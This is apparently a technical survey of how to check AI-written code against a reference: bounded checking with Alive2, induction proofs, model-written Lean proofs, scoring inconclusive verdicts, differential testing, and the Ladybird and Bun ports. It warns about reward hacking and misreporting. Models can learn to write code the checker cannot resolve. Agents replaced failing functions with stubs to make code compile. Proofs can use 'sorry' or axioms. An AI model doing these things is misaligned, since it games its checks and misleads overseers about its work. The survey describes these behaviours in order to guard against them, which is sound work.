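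One of those bugs affected code that changes one byte in a group of 16. If the position was above 15, the result in LLVM IR was poison, but the machine code overwrote unrelated memory. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. A test that compares only outputs could easily miss the error, because the damage occurs elsewhere in memory.

Alive2's developers also run it automatically every day on the unit tests of LLVM's latest version. *High Throughput Formal Methods Assisted Fuzzing for LLVM* presents *alive-mutate*, a tool that randomly modifies hand-written tests, optimizes them and uses Alive2 to check the results. In 2026, Liao and colleagues still described Alive2 as the state of the art for checking LLVM optimizations.

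### What a bounded "correct" means

Alive2's acceptance of a candidate means that the candidate refines the reference for every input on which both functions finish within the allowed number of loop iterations, at the given integer widths and under Alive2's model of LLVM IR. This verdict also depends on Alive2's roughly 23,000 lines of code, Z3 and LLVM's parser working correctly. Together, they form the trusted computing base. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make Z3 give wrong answers.

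Alive2 can miss differences that appear only after more iterations than its loop bound allows. Suppose a reference counts the spaces in a text with a 32-bit counter, and a candidate uses an 8-bit counter, which wraps from 255 to 0. Both functions go through the loop once per character. With a bound of 64 iterations, Alive2 considers only texts of up to 64 characters. The two counts always agree on these, so it accepts the candidate. On a text of 256 spaces, however, the reference returns 256 and the candidate returns 0, a difference Alive2 cannot find with a bound below 256 iterations.

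A higher bound would catch the bug, but every extra copy of the loop body makes the formula longer. When Lopes and colleagues raised the bound on LLVM's unit tests, Alive2 proved fewer functions correct because it ran out of time or memory more often. They recommend at least two copies for optimizations that don't change loops, so that the check covers a jump back to the start of the loop. An optimization that merges 32 iterations into one needs 64 copies to cover two iterations of the new loop. A compiler developer can apply these rules because they know what the optimization does, but a grader who receives a rewritten loop from a language model may have no such basis for choosing a bound.

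Integer width also limits what Alive2 proves. An unsigned 8-bit x is always at most 255, so Alive2 would accept a candidate that replaces the test x ≤ 255 with true. The replacement is wrong for 16-bit integers, where x = 256 is a counterexample. Alive2 cannot prove a rewrite for all widths at once, so someone who shrinks the integers to avoid a timeout has checked a different program from the one in use.

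### Code that Alive2 cannot check

Alive2 compares one function with another, so it cannot validate a change that spans several functions, such as inlining, which copies a function's body into its caller. Running it on such a change may produce spurious counterexamples. This matters for AI-written refactorings because a model often moves part of a function into a new helper, and the call to the helper has no counterpart in the reference. A grader could have the compiler inline the helper before the check, but would then also have to trust the compiler's inlining.

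Berger and colleagues list unbounded loops and exception handling among the features that Alive2 still did not support in 2025. It also did not support type-based aliasing, rules that let a compiler assume that pointers to different types refer to different memory.

Even supported code can be too hard for the solver. Floating-point arithmetic, division of wide integers and complicated memory operations are common causes of timeouts. Liao and colleagues give an example with unsigned 32-bit integers in which the reference tests whether (x / y) · y ≤ x and the candidate returns true. The replacement is correct because rounding down can only make the left side smaller, but Alive2 had not proved it after two hours. The solver works on a large circuit for the division and multiplication, which obscures the simple algebraic argument.

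Checking less code at a time can help. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes an extension of Alive2 that marks the instructions each optimization changes and validates only the marked fragment. This requires a compiler that records its changes, which a grader of AI-written code usually doesn't have.

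## Equivalence proofs for all inputs and all loop iterations

A bounded check such as Alive2's doesn't cover loop iterations beyond its limit, but a proof by mathematical induction covers all of them. If a statement holds before the first iteration and every iteration preserves it, then it holds after any number of iterations. To compare two programs this way, the statement has to relate the variables of one program to those of the other.

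### Simulation relations

A simulation relation is a table of such statements. Each row gives a point in the reference, a point in the candidate, and a condition on both programs' variables that holds whenever the programs are at those two points. As Dahiya and Bansal explain in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations*, the table proves equivalence if it meets these requirements:

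1. **Start:** equal inputs make the condition at the two entry points true.
2. **Step:** if the condition in one row holds and both programs run on to the next pair of points in the table, the condition for that pair holds too.
3. **End:** the condition at the two exits implies equal observable behavior.

The programs must also branch together, so when one leaves its loop, the other must be at a point that the table pairs with the exit. A step may cover several instructions in one program and none in the other.

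Necula calls a simulation relation a witness that two pieces of code are equivalent. Given the relation, a checker only has to examine the loop-free stretches of code between the program points listed in it, and an SMT solver can often do this.

A loop invariant is the counterpart for a single program. *Quokka* (2025) gives the standard conditions: the invariant holds when the loop begins, every iteration preserves it, and it implies the desired result when the loop ends.

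### Summing the numbers from 1 to n

In this example, the reference adds up the numbers one at a time and the candidate uses a formula.

```
reference(n):
  i = 0
  s = 0
  while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
  return s

candidate(n):
  return n * (n + 1) / 2
```

Let the domain be all integers n ≥ 0, with no upper limit on their size. The candidate has no loop, so it waits while the reference iterates. The following relation holds each time the reference is about to test its loop condition:

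**s = i(i + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n**

At the start, i and s are both 0, so the relation holds. For the step, assume that it holds and that i < n. The loop body raises i to i + 1 and adds this new value to s, which gives

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.

This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The new i is still at most n, because the old one was below n. When the loop ends, i is at most n but no longer below it, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2, which the candidate returns. Without the condition i ≤ n, the proof would fail here, because it would not rule out i > n.

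The loop always ends because i rises by 1 until it reaches n. Some tools do not check termination. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) describes partial equivalence as the most common definition of equivalence, under which two functions must give the same output for the same input if both terminate. A candidate that never returns would pass, so a grader who relies on partial equivalence has to check termination separately.

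With fixed-width integers, the two programs are no longer equivalent. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic with n = 16, the reference returns 136, but the candidate computes 16 · 17 = 272, which wraps to 16, and returns 8. Halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying fixes this case, but at n = 255 the sum n + 1 wraps to 0, so the candidate returns 0 while the reference returns 128.

A correct version must compute (n + 1)/2 for odd n without overflow, for instance as n/2 rounded down, plus 1. In the relation, s now equals the remainder of i(i + 1)/2 after division by 256. If the loop's condition were i ≤ n, with i increasing after each addition, the loop would never end for n = 255, because an 8-bit i cannot exceed 255.

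In C, overflowing a signed 32-bit integer is undefined behavior. The reference's sum fits for every n up to 65,535, but the candidate's product overflows once n reaches 46,341. The candidate does not refine the reference, because its behavior is undefined for n from 46,341 to 65,535, where the reference's is defined. Above 65,535 the reference overflows too, so refinement allows the candidate to do anything.

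Wraparound also makes proofs harder to find automatically. When Felsing and colleagues added it to their two recursive versions of this sum, their tool found no proof within ten minutes.

### Searching for the relation

Checking a simulation relation is much easier than finding one, and Dahiya and Bansal note that no algorithm can find one in every case. The search involves deciding which points in the two programs correspond, which is called alignment, and finding conditions that hold at those points.

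Aligning the two programs poorly complicates the conditions that the equivalence proof needs. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of combining a pair of loops into one "product program". Running one loop after the other requires a full description of what each computes. Running them in lockstep, one iteration of each at a time, often requires only a simple relation between their variables, but it works only if both loops run the same number of times.

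Regression verification, which compares successive versions of a program, began with a fixed guess for the relation. In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman assume that matching function calls with equal arguments return equal results. This fails on the recursive sum because the optimized version passes a running total as an extra argument. Felsing and colleagues instead leave the relation as a placeholder and have a solver search for a formula that satisfies all the conditions. If one loop ends early, their rule lets the other continue alone. Their tool proved equivalence for 20 of 23 pairs of equivalent programs, each pair no longer than 53 lines, while Godlin and Strichman's tool proved it for 8.

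One of those 20 needed human help. The reference counted a number's digits by repeatedly dividing by 10, and the faster version did one division for every four in the reference. The tool couldn't match one iteration to four, so the researchers first copied the reference's loop body four times by hand. *KestRel* (2024) describes a tool that automates such rearrangements. It applies rewriting rules that unroll or merge loops, and searches for a form that is easy to verify.

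Data-driven tools, such as the one in *Data-driven equivalence checking* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2013), use test runs to guess the relation. In an example from Churchill and colleagues, the reference flips the bits of one array element per iteration and the candidate flips those of two. If the length is odd, the candidate handles the first element separately. Their tool runs both functions on the same tests and looks for moments when both have reached the same array address, which pairs two iterations of the reference with one of the candidate. It then collects equations and inequalities that hold at those moments in every test and discards any that an SMT solver cannot prove. The finished proof covers all inputs because the tests only suggest the relation and the solver proves it.

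Churchill and colleagues proved that 55 of 56 compiler-optimized loops were equivalent to less optimized versions. The median proof took 45 hours of processor time and the longest took 1,166. They also proved, in 3.3 minutes, that the widely used GNU C library's hand-optimized function for measuring text length is equivalent to a simple reference. The benchmarks excluded function calls and two-dimensional arrays, and the researchers replaced floating-point numbers with integers.

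Dahiya and Bansal's tool tries possible alignments one after another and backtracks when a proof fails. It proved equivalence for about 74% of the functions in a standard benchmark collection without knowing which optimizations four C compilers had applied. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (Rose and Bansal, 2024) handles C functions of more than 100 lines, including functions with arrays whose size is unknown until the program runs.

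These tools depend on the two programs having a similar structure, which compilers usually preserve. Felsing and colleagues think an automatic proof is unlikely when someone replaces a whole algorithm, such as bubble sort with quicksort. A language model asked to speed up a program may make this kind of replacement.

### Letting an untrusted model write the proof

A language model can propose an alignment or an invariant that no fixed search procedure would try. Its proposals are often wrong. *LimICE* (2026) reports that models struggle to produce completely correct loop invariants directly. If the checker is reliable, a wrong proposal wastes time but cannot make an incorrect candidate pass. We can trust a proof that passes without knowing how the model found it or whether the same model wrote the candidate, because the checker examines every step.

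Compiler researchers used this division of labor before language models could write proofs. In *Crellvm*, Kang, Kim and colleagues extended parts of LLVM's optimizer to output a proof with each optimized program. A separate checker, which they had verified in the proof assistant Coq, examined the proofs, so the code that generated them did not have to be trusted. They found four bugs that had been in LLVM for seven or eight years.

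Lean works in a similar way, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains. A human or machine writes commands called tactics, which Lean uses to build a complete proof in its own formal language. Lean's kernel then checks that proof, so a tactic can be a lucky guess without weakening it.

Language models can already write long proofs about programs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler. A model wrote them in days with high-level human guidance, whereas experts had needed months for a closely related proof.

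### Trivet

Trivet, which Liao and colleagues presented in September 2026, applies this approach to LLVM optimizations. It takes a reference and a candidate in LLVM IR and tries to prove or disprove in Lean that the candidate refines the reference.

An ordinary program, without a language model, first writes the theorem and a proof outline called a scaffold. The scaffold splits the proof into cases according to where each function could produce poison or immediate undefined behavior. The scaffold itself proves the cases where the reference has immediate undefined behavior and, after ruling out immediate undefined behavior in the candidate, those where the reference returns poison.

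In the remaining cases, the scaffold leaves typed holes, which are gaps labeled with the exact statement to be proved. One hole might require a proof that both functions return the same value, and another a proof that an addition in the candidate cannot overflow. The language model, GPT-5.5, fills the holes. If Lean rejects an attempt, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

At the same time, Trivet prompts the model for a counterexample. The model supplies only concrete inputs and, where necessary, integer widths. A fixed procedure then builds a proof in which Lean's kernel evaluates both functions on those inputs and confirms the violation. The model gets up to five attempts, and Trivet stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof of either equivalence or a violation.

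For loops, the model also has to find the invariant. In one example, the reference divides n by a, rounds down to get x, and counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The candidate computes n/(a · b) directly, also rounding down. With n = 47, a = 3 and b = 5, the reference starts from 15 and subtracts 5 three times, and the candidate divides 47 by 15 and also gets 3. If q is the number of subtractions so far, the model's invariant includes

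**q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a · b)⌋**

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so the total stays the same. When x falls below b, ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q equals the candidate's result. The invariant also states that a · b is positive and fits in 64 bits, which rules out overflow and division by zero.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations based on real LLVM cases, half of them correct and half incorrect. It decided 147 of them, with a limit of two hours per transformation. "Any width" in the table means that one theorem covers every permitted integer width.

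| Transformations | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no loop, fixed width | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Correct, no loop, any width | 30 of 30 | not supported |
| Incorrect, no loop, fixed width | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Incorrect, no loop, any width | 30 of 30 | not supported |
| Correct, with loop | 14 of 14 | not run |
| Incorrect, with loop | 13 of 14 | not run |

For the comparison with Alive2, the researchers picked 30 correct fixed-width transformations without loops, 15 that Alive2 could prove within ten seconds and 15 that it could not, so the results depend on that selection. Alive2 proved each of the easy ones in under a second, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. Given two hours, Alive2 proved 5 of the hard ones, and Trivet proved all 15. It therefore makes sense for a grader to try the solver first and use the model when the solver times out.

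In the one undecided case, the reference starts from 0 and adds x n times, while the candidate returns x · n. If n is 0 and x is poison, the reference never uses x and returns 0, but the candidate returns poison. The model failed to find this counterexample in five attempts. The error is easy to overlook because the arithmetic is correct for every ordinary number.

Without the scaffold, the model had to write whole proofs from scratch and completed 26 fewer. It proved 47 of the 60 correct transformations without loops, compared with all 60 when it had the scaffold. On the 47 it proved both ways, the scaffold reduced the average time from 51 minutes to 12 and the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47. The scaffold also reduced the average cost of refuting an incorrect transformation without a loop from $3.15 to $0.08.

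Trivet supports only integer instructions, so it cannot check code that uses memory or floating-point numbers. The reference may contain one simple loop, but the candidate cannot contain any loops. Most programs that a language model translates or refactors fall outside these limits. Kim and colleagues use AI-assisted proofs for a broader task, translation from C to Rust.

### What a checked proof still depends on

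Lean's kernel checks a proof about a mathematical model of LLVM IR, so the model must describe each instruction correctly. Liao and colleagues had to add immediate undefined behavior and several instructions to an existing Lean model. If the model contains a mistake, the kernel could accept a valid proof about a language slightly different from LLVM IR.

Kang and colleagues nearly made such a mistake. One LLVM optimization relied on the assumption that constant expressions never cause undefined behavior, but LLVM allows constant expressions that divide by zero. They copied the assumption into a rule for their checker, which would then have accepted the faulty optimization. They discovered the error, and the LLVM bug behind it, when they tried to prove the rule correct in Coq.

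The theorem also has to state the intended requirement. If it assumed that n is both positive and negative, it would hold for every candidate, and the kernel would accept its proof. Trivet reduces this risk by generating the theorem with ordinary code and forbidding the model to change it, but somebody still has to trust that code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large mathematical proof that language models wrote in Lean. Because the kernel could not check whether the formal theorem matched the published one, people reviewed the formal statement and every definition it relied on.

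Finally, the checker has to reject incomplete proofs. In Lean, a model could write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom, which is a statement accepted without proof. Trivet therefore rejects proofs that contain "sorry" or rely on axioms other than Lean's standard ones. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) applies similar rules to proofs by Claude Opus 5.5 that pairs of mathematical statements are equivalent. With these rules, a grader has to trust Lean's small kernel and the code that enforces the rules, but not the model that wrote the proof.

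## Undecidability, timeouts and how to score an inconclusive verdict

Equivalence checkers sometimes stop without a verdict. Better engineering can make this rarer but cannot eliminate it, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Anyone who grades code with a checker therefore needs a rule for scoring candidates whose equivalence to the reference is neither proved nor refuted, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two models.

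### The halting argument

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program P stops when run on an input I. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) explains for C programmers why no program can do this in every case. Suppose a function halts(P, I) always gave the right answer. We could then write a program that reads P, loops forever if halts(P, P) is true, and stops otherwise. Given its own source code, this program would stop exactly when halts returns false, so the answer from halts would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

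Now suppose an algorithm could decide equivalence. To find out whether P stops on I, one could give it these two programs:

```
reference(x):
  return 0

candidate(x):
  run P on I
  return 0
```

If P stops on I, the candidate returns 0 for every x and is equivalent to the reference. If P runs forever, the candidate never returns and is not equivalent. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

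Equivalence is undecidable even when both programs always terminate. For example, the reference could return 0 on every input x, while the candidate runs a program P on a fixed input I for x steps and returns 1 if P has stopped by then, or 0 if it hasn't. Both always finish, but they are equivalent exactly when P never stops on I, so deciding equivalence would solve the halting problem.

If two programs always finish but give different outputs for some whole number, running both on 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually reveals the difference. If they are equivalent, this search never ends, and the matches so far never rule out a later difference.

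### Decidable classes and their cost

Equivalence is decidable for sufficiently restricted programs, such as loop-free code on fixed-width numbers, which always finishes and has finitely many inputs. Two 64-bit arguments have 2^128 combinations, too many to try, so checkers turn the question into a Boolean formula. Deciding whether such a formula can be made true is NP-complete. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, although solvers do much better on many practical formulas.

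A hardware circuit with memory has finitely many states, so a checker can in principle decide whether two circuits are equivalent by exploring every pair of states they reach together. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. Equivalence is decidable for the same reason when software is confined to a fixed amount of memory, but a single kilobyte allows 2^8192 states.

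Equivalence of SQL queries is undecidable in general. It is NP-complete for queries that only join tables, filter rows by equality and pick columns, if the comparison ignores duplicate rows.

*Characterizing Minimal Semantics-preserving Slices of predicate-linear, Free, Liberal Program Schemas* (2017) reviews decidability results for program schemas, which are program outlines that leave the basic operations unspecified. Equivalence is decidable for a restrictive class introduced by Ianov, but Paterson proved by reduction from the halting problem that it is undecidable for schemas in general.

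### Why checkers give up in practice

Most missing verdicts have more ordinary causes than undecidability, and one is arithmetic. A simple circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers needs one small unit per bit, but a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which makes 4,096 pairs. Division is also slow to check. In a comment under *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, which he wrote with Lopes, Regehr says that the running time of Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, "goes through the roof" with a wide division. Alive2 also encodes each function as a whole, as Liao and colleagues point out, so the solver's work grows rapidly with the number of instructions.

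Unrolling loops lengthens the formula, and nondeterministic choices, such as those undef creates, can make Z3 return "unknown" before the time limit. More time won't help if the checker lacks a model of a library function or a processor-specific instruction.

A timeout is poor evidence that a candidate is wrong. *Quokka* reports a manual check of 50 timeouts in a system where a language model proposes loop invariants. In some, the proposed invariant was correct and trivial, but the solver still could not prove it in time.

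The share of unresolved cases varies widely between studies. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on SQLite and four other C programs. Of about 24,200 pairs of functions, 53% used a feature Alive2 didn't support, and it ran out of time on 23% and out of memory on 2%. Alive2 decided 34% of the pairs from gzip but only 16% of those from bzip2, also a compression program.

*LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) reports on loops that GPT-4 rewrote to process several array elements at once. Of 149 loops, 125 had at least one rewrite that passed a test comparing outputs. Alive2 in its default form left 82 of the 125 unresolved, partly because it did not support some of the vector instructions. The researchers then unrolled the original loops in the C code before compiling them, and for some programs checked each array position separately. This reduced the unresolved cases to 31 without changing GPT-4's code.

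*LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to make local optimizations in LLVM IR and had a much lower rate.

| Code checked with Alive2 | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's optimizations of five C programs | about 24,200 | 78% |
| GPT-4's vectorized loops, default settings | 125 | 66% |
| GPT-4's vectorized loops, reformulated queries | 125 | 25% |
| Local optimizations by Fang and colleagues' final model | 4,386 | 1.5% |

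The last figure is low partly because Fang and colleagues selected short functions for which Alive2 could already prove LLVM's own optimization correct, and excluded those that timed out.

### Four rules for unresolved candidates

Suppose two models each write 100 candidates. For model A, the checker proves 55 correct, refutes 20 and leaves 25 unresolved. For model B, it proves 60, refutes 35 and leaves 5 unresolved.

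| Rule for unresolved candidates | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as fail | 55% | 60% | B |
| Count as pass | 80% | 65% | A |
| Drop | 55/75 = 73.3% | 60/95 = 63.2% | A |
| Fall back on tests, if 80% of them pass | 75% | 64% | A |

If the checker's verdicts are right, A has between 55 and 80 correct candidates and B has between 60 and 65. Let q be the share of unresolved candidates that are correct, and assume it is the same for both models. A then has more correct candidates than B when 55 + 25q > 60 + 5q, or when q is above one quarter.

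**Counting an inconclusive verdict as a failure** suits a system that never uses unproved code. Fang and colleagues keep the original code whenever verification fails, while *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) has the model try again. Such a system can't use an unresolved candidate even if it is correct, so a score of zero is accurate. However, the rule underestimates how often a model writes correct code.

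Some tools count an inconclusive verdict as a pass. SpotIt, a checker for database queries, treats a timeout as agreement. Bagnara and colleagues describe the same policy in tools that check C code against coding rules. Some of these tools cannot report an inconclusive result, so they report nothing and miss real violations. Bagnara and colleagues consider such tools unsuitable for safety-related development.

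One option is to drop inconclusive cases. In a benchmark where agents add missing optimizations to LLVM, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*) left unresolved test cases out of every analysis and removed tasks in which more than 10% of the cases were unresolved.

Dropping unresolved candidates assumes that they are correct as often as the others. The GPT-4 loops allow a partial check. Alive2's default settings decided 43 of them, of which 26 (60%) were correct. Reformulated queries decided another 51, of which 31 (61%) were correct. The assumption held for those 51, but it is unknown how many of the remaining 31 are correct.

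Dropping inconclusive verdicts also means models are scored on different tasks, since A's score covers 75 candidates and B's covers 95. Xu and colleagues avoid this when they compare agents directly with human developers by dropping a test case for everyone if Alive2 cannot resolve it for the human or any agent.

**Falling back on tests** keeps every candidate but mixes two standards of evidence. All 125 vectorized loops had passed a test, yet Alive2 refuted 37 of the 94 it eventually decided. Passing that test was weak evidence, and counting it as equal to a proof would have inflated the score.

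Some researchers use a language model as the fallback. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on a formal tool's past verdicts to predict the outcome in cases that are hard for such tools, but the predictions come without a proof. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM, which combines a bounded checker with a language model as judge. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) proposes sharing the checking between the compiler and the running program, because symbolic verification alone covers too few of the optimizations that models write.

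### Which candidates stay unresolved

Equivalence is easier to prove when the candidate is similar to the reference, as in regression verification. If the reference computes (a + b) · c and the candidate keeps that expression, the solver can match the two without reasoning about multiplication. A candidate that computes a · c + b · c is also correct in wraparound arithmetic, but a solver that works on circuits has to prove that two multipliers followed by an adder always give the same result as an adder followed by one multiplier.

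Counting unresolved candidates as failures favors models that stay close to the reference. Ye and colleagues note that a rewrite can be equivalent and fast but too hard to prove within the available budget, while one that is easy to prove may bring little improvement.

The safest candidate is an exact copy of the input. Before Fang and colleagues trained their model, Alive2 verified 73.2% of its outputs, but 56.8% of all outputs were exact copies and only 16.4% were both correct and different from the input.

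Singh and colleagues' system, which accepts only rewrites that Alive2 proves correct, was also conservative. It made fewer changes than the conventional optimizer whose output it was trained on, and its programs were slower on about 76% of the benchmarks. The filter may have contributed, but the model may also have proposed fewer changes even without it, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

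Counting unresolved candidates as passes, or dropping them, favors code that is hard to check. If all 35 of model B's wrong candidates became too complicated for the checker, B would score 100% under either rule without writing any more correct programs. Its score would stay at 60% if unresolved candidates counted as failures.

### What to report

A benchmark should publish the numbers of proved, refuted and unresolved candidates so that readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose. If it needs a headline figure, the proved share is the safest choice, since unverifiable code cannot raise it. The benchmark should show the upper limit alongside that figure, giving ranges of 55–80% for model A and 60–65% for model B. For optimization tasks, it should also publish how many of the proved candidates are copies.

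The unresolved cases need a breakdown by cause. More time or a different method may settle a timeout, as Trivet's Lean proofs did for some of Alive2's timeouts, but an unsupported instruction stays unresolved until someone adds a model of it.

Time and memory limits affect the verdicts. When Lopes and colleagues raised the limit for each solver call from one minute to five, the number of violations found rose by up to 17%. Lopes and Regehr observed that Alive2 reports some bugs only when the solver has almost run out of time, so a test may fail in one run and not in the next. Z3 can be limited by steps instead of time, which makes results easier to repeat.

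The report should also include the tool's version and settings, including the loop bound. The same code may get a different score with a newer checker, and without the version number it would be hard to tell why.

Finally, the graders can settle a random sample of the unresolved candidates by hand or with a slower method. For models A and B, the sample only has to show whether the share of correct candidates is clearly above or below a quarter.

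### When the score is a training reward

If unresolved candidates count as passes, or if training skips them, a model can learn to avoid penalties by writing code that the checker cannot resolve. An unresolved candidate should therefore score no higher than a refuted one.

This strict rule may teach the model to return its input, so the reward also has to require progress on the task. In their last training stage, Fang and colleagues gave a reward only if Alive2 proved the candidate equivalent to the original and the candidate's estimated running time was lower, so a copy received no reward. Of the final model's outputs, 89.9% were verified and only 1.5% were copies. An earlier stage had already made copies rare by giving extra credit for matching LLVM's optimized code. The training data excluded functions that timed out, so the result doesn't show how the method works on code that is hard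 to verify.

The time limit for checking proofs affects what the model learns. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compares limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 15-second limit gave the best results. The 5-second limit gave the worst, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer to check, so the model received too few rewards. Shorter limits did encourage concise proofs, which the researchers think may help the model on new problems.

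Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when complete proofs are rare, but it makes the reward harder to interpret. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where code that builds but does not verify earns some credit. A rising reward could then mean that more programs verify, or only that more programs build or exploit the scoring. Tracking the proved, refuted and unresolved counts separately during training would distinguish most of these cases.

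## Running both programs: differential testing and judgments by language models

When a solver runs out of time and nobody can find a proof, a grader can still use differential testing, which compares the two programs' results on the same inputs. It needs no formal model of either language, so it works on floating-point code, library calls and whole applications. Graders also use it to check decompiled functions with fuzzed arguments, and database queries with test databases. A mismatch gives the grader the input that produced it, but agreement shows only that the programs match on the inputs tried.

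Both programs have to run under the same conditions. If they read the clock or draw random numbers, the grader has to give both the same values, or their outputs will differ even when the candidate is correct. The grader also needs a time limit, and a candidate that exceeds it may be slow or may never return.

### Choosing the inputs

The reference's existing tests are the easiest inputs to get. They cover cases that mattered to earlier developers, but Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MATCHFIXAGENT* that such tests often miss important inputs, which leads to false claims of equivalence. A random generator can supply as many inputs as the grader has time to run, but a parser may reject nearly all of them at the first few characters. Property-based testing, which Hughes used on search trees, avoids this by using generators that build only valid random inputs.

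Coverage-guided fuzzing starts from a few inputs and changes them at random. It keeps each changed input that makes the program execute new code, so it gradually gets past the early checks. Ibrahimzada and colleagues note that fuzzers also generate invalid inputs, which can make a correct translation look wrong, and that they are poor at building the complex objects that functions in real projects take as arguments.

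### What n agreeing tests show

Suppose a grader draws inputs independently from some distribution, and the candidate disagrees with the reference on a fraction p of them. The chance that n tests all agree is (1 − p)^n. This chance equals 5% when

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n agreeing tests would happen less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 agreeing tests, the grader can therefore put the failure rate at 0.3% or less with 95% confidence.

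Random testing can miss serious bugs. If a candidate is wrong on exactly one 32-bit input, a million random tests have a 0.02% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the grader would need about 12.9 billion random tests, three times as many as it takes to try every input once.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Users may send different inputs, and an attacker who knows a failing input can send it every time. A fixed test suite isn't a random sample, so dividing 3 by the number of its tests doesn't give a valid bound on the failure rate.

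Coding agents often run the tests and revise their code until it passes. Passing those tests is then much weaker evidence that the code agrees with the reference on other inputs, so the grader needs inputs the agent has not seen. Testing many candidates also weakens the evidence. A candidate that fails on 1% of inputs passes 300 random tests about 5% of the time, so about five out of 100 such candidates would pass.

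### The Ladybird port

*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes the first step in moving parts of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust. Kling, who founded the project, used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to translate the front end of LibJS, the browser's JavaScript engine. The front end reads a script, builds a syntax tree that represents its structure, and generates bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine executes.

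Kling decided what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. He estimates that doing it by hand would have taken him several months.

From the start, he required the Rust version to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the C++ version. He found no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript conformance suite, or on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Every syntax tree and all the bytecode were identical.

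Kling also browsed the web in a lockstep mode, which runs both versions on every script that a page loads and checks that their output matches. The project's February newsletter, Ladybird (2026), reports that the Rust version is now the default and that a single setting turns on the lockstep comparison or brings back the C++ version. Lockstep mode lets any website serve as a test without anyone writing down the expected results. Running both versions is easy here because generating bytecode changes nothing outside the engine. If a program sends emails or updates a database, running two copies would repeat those actions, so a tester has to intercept one copy's actions.

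Comparing bytecode reveals much more than comparing the results of running a script. Suppose a script calls one function if x is above 10 and another if it isn't. A test with x = 3 never runs the first call, so a mistake in translating it goes unnoticed. Identical bytecode rules out that mistake for every x, because the same engine then executes the same instructions. Matching bytecode is therefore practically a proof of equivalence for that script, though it doesn't prove that the two front ends agree on others. Comparing the syntax trees as well helps to locate mistakes. If the trees match but the bytecode doesn't, the error is in the later stages.

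The disadvantage is that identical bytecode is a stricter requirement than equivalence. Two compilers can keep the same values in different registers without changing what a script does. To pass the comparison, the Rust code had to assign registers the same way as the C++ code, and Kling acknowledges that the result isn't idiomatic Rust. He plans to simplify it once the team is comfortable retiring the C++ version.

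### The Bun port

A much larger port, of Bun in May 2026, relied mainly on existing tests. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, considers this crucial to the project. On Debian Linux, the port passed 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. This was a sensible precaution because, when he had asked for code that compiled, the coding agents had replaced functions that had errors with stubs.

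The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner describes four in detail:

| Code | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion with a side effect | Runs in every build | Vanishes from release builds, which broke live reloading in some projects |
| Reading UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes | Ignores the last byte | Panics |
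| List of long filenames | Holds 8.4 million | Holds 270,272, because of a leftover placeholder value |
| Color markers in printed text | Affect only the programmer's template | Also affect inserted text, which garbled package names |

Real projects exceeded the new filename limit and crashed, but smaller projects would have behaved the same on both versions. The assertion bug did not occur in debug builds, so a tester has to compare the builds that users will run.

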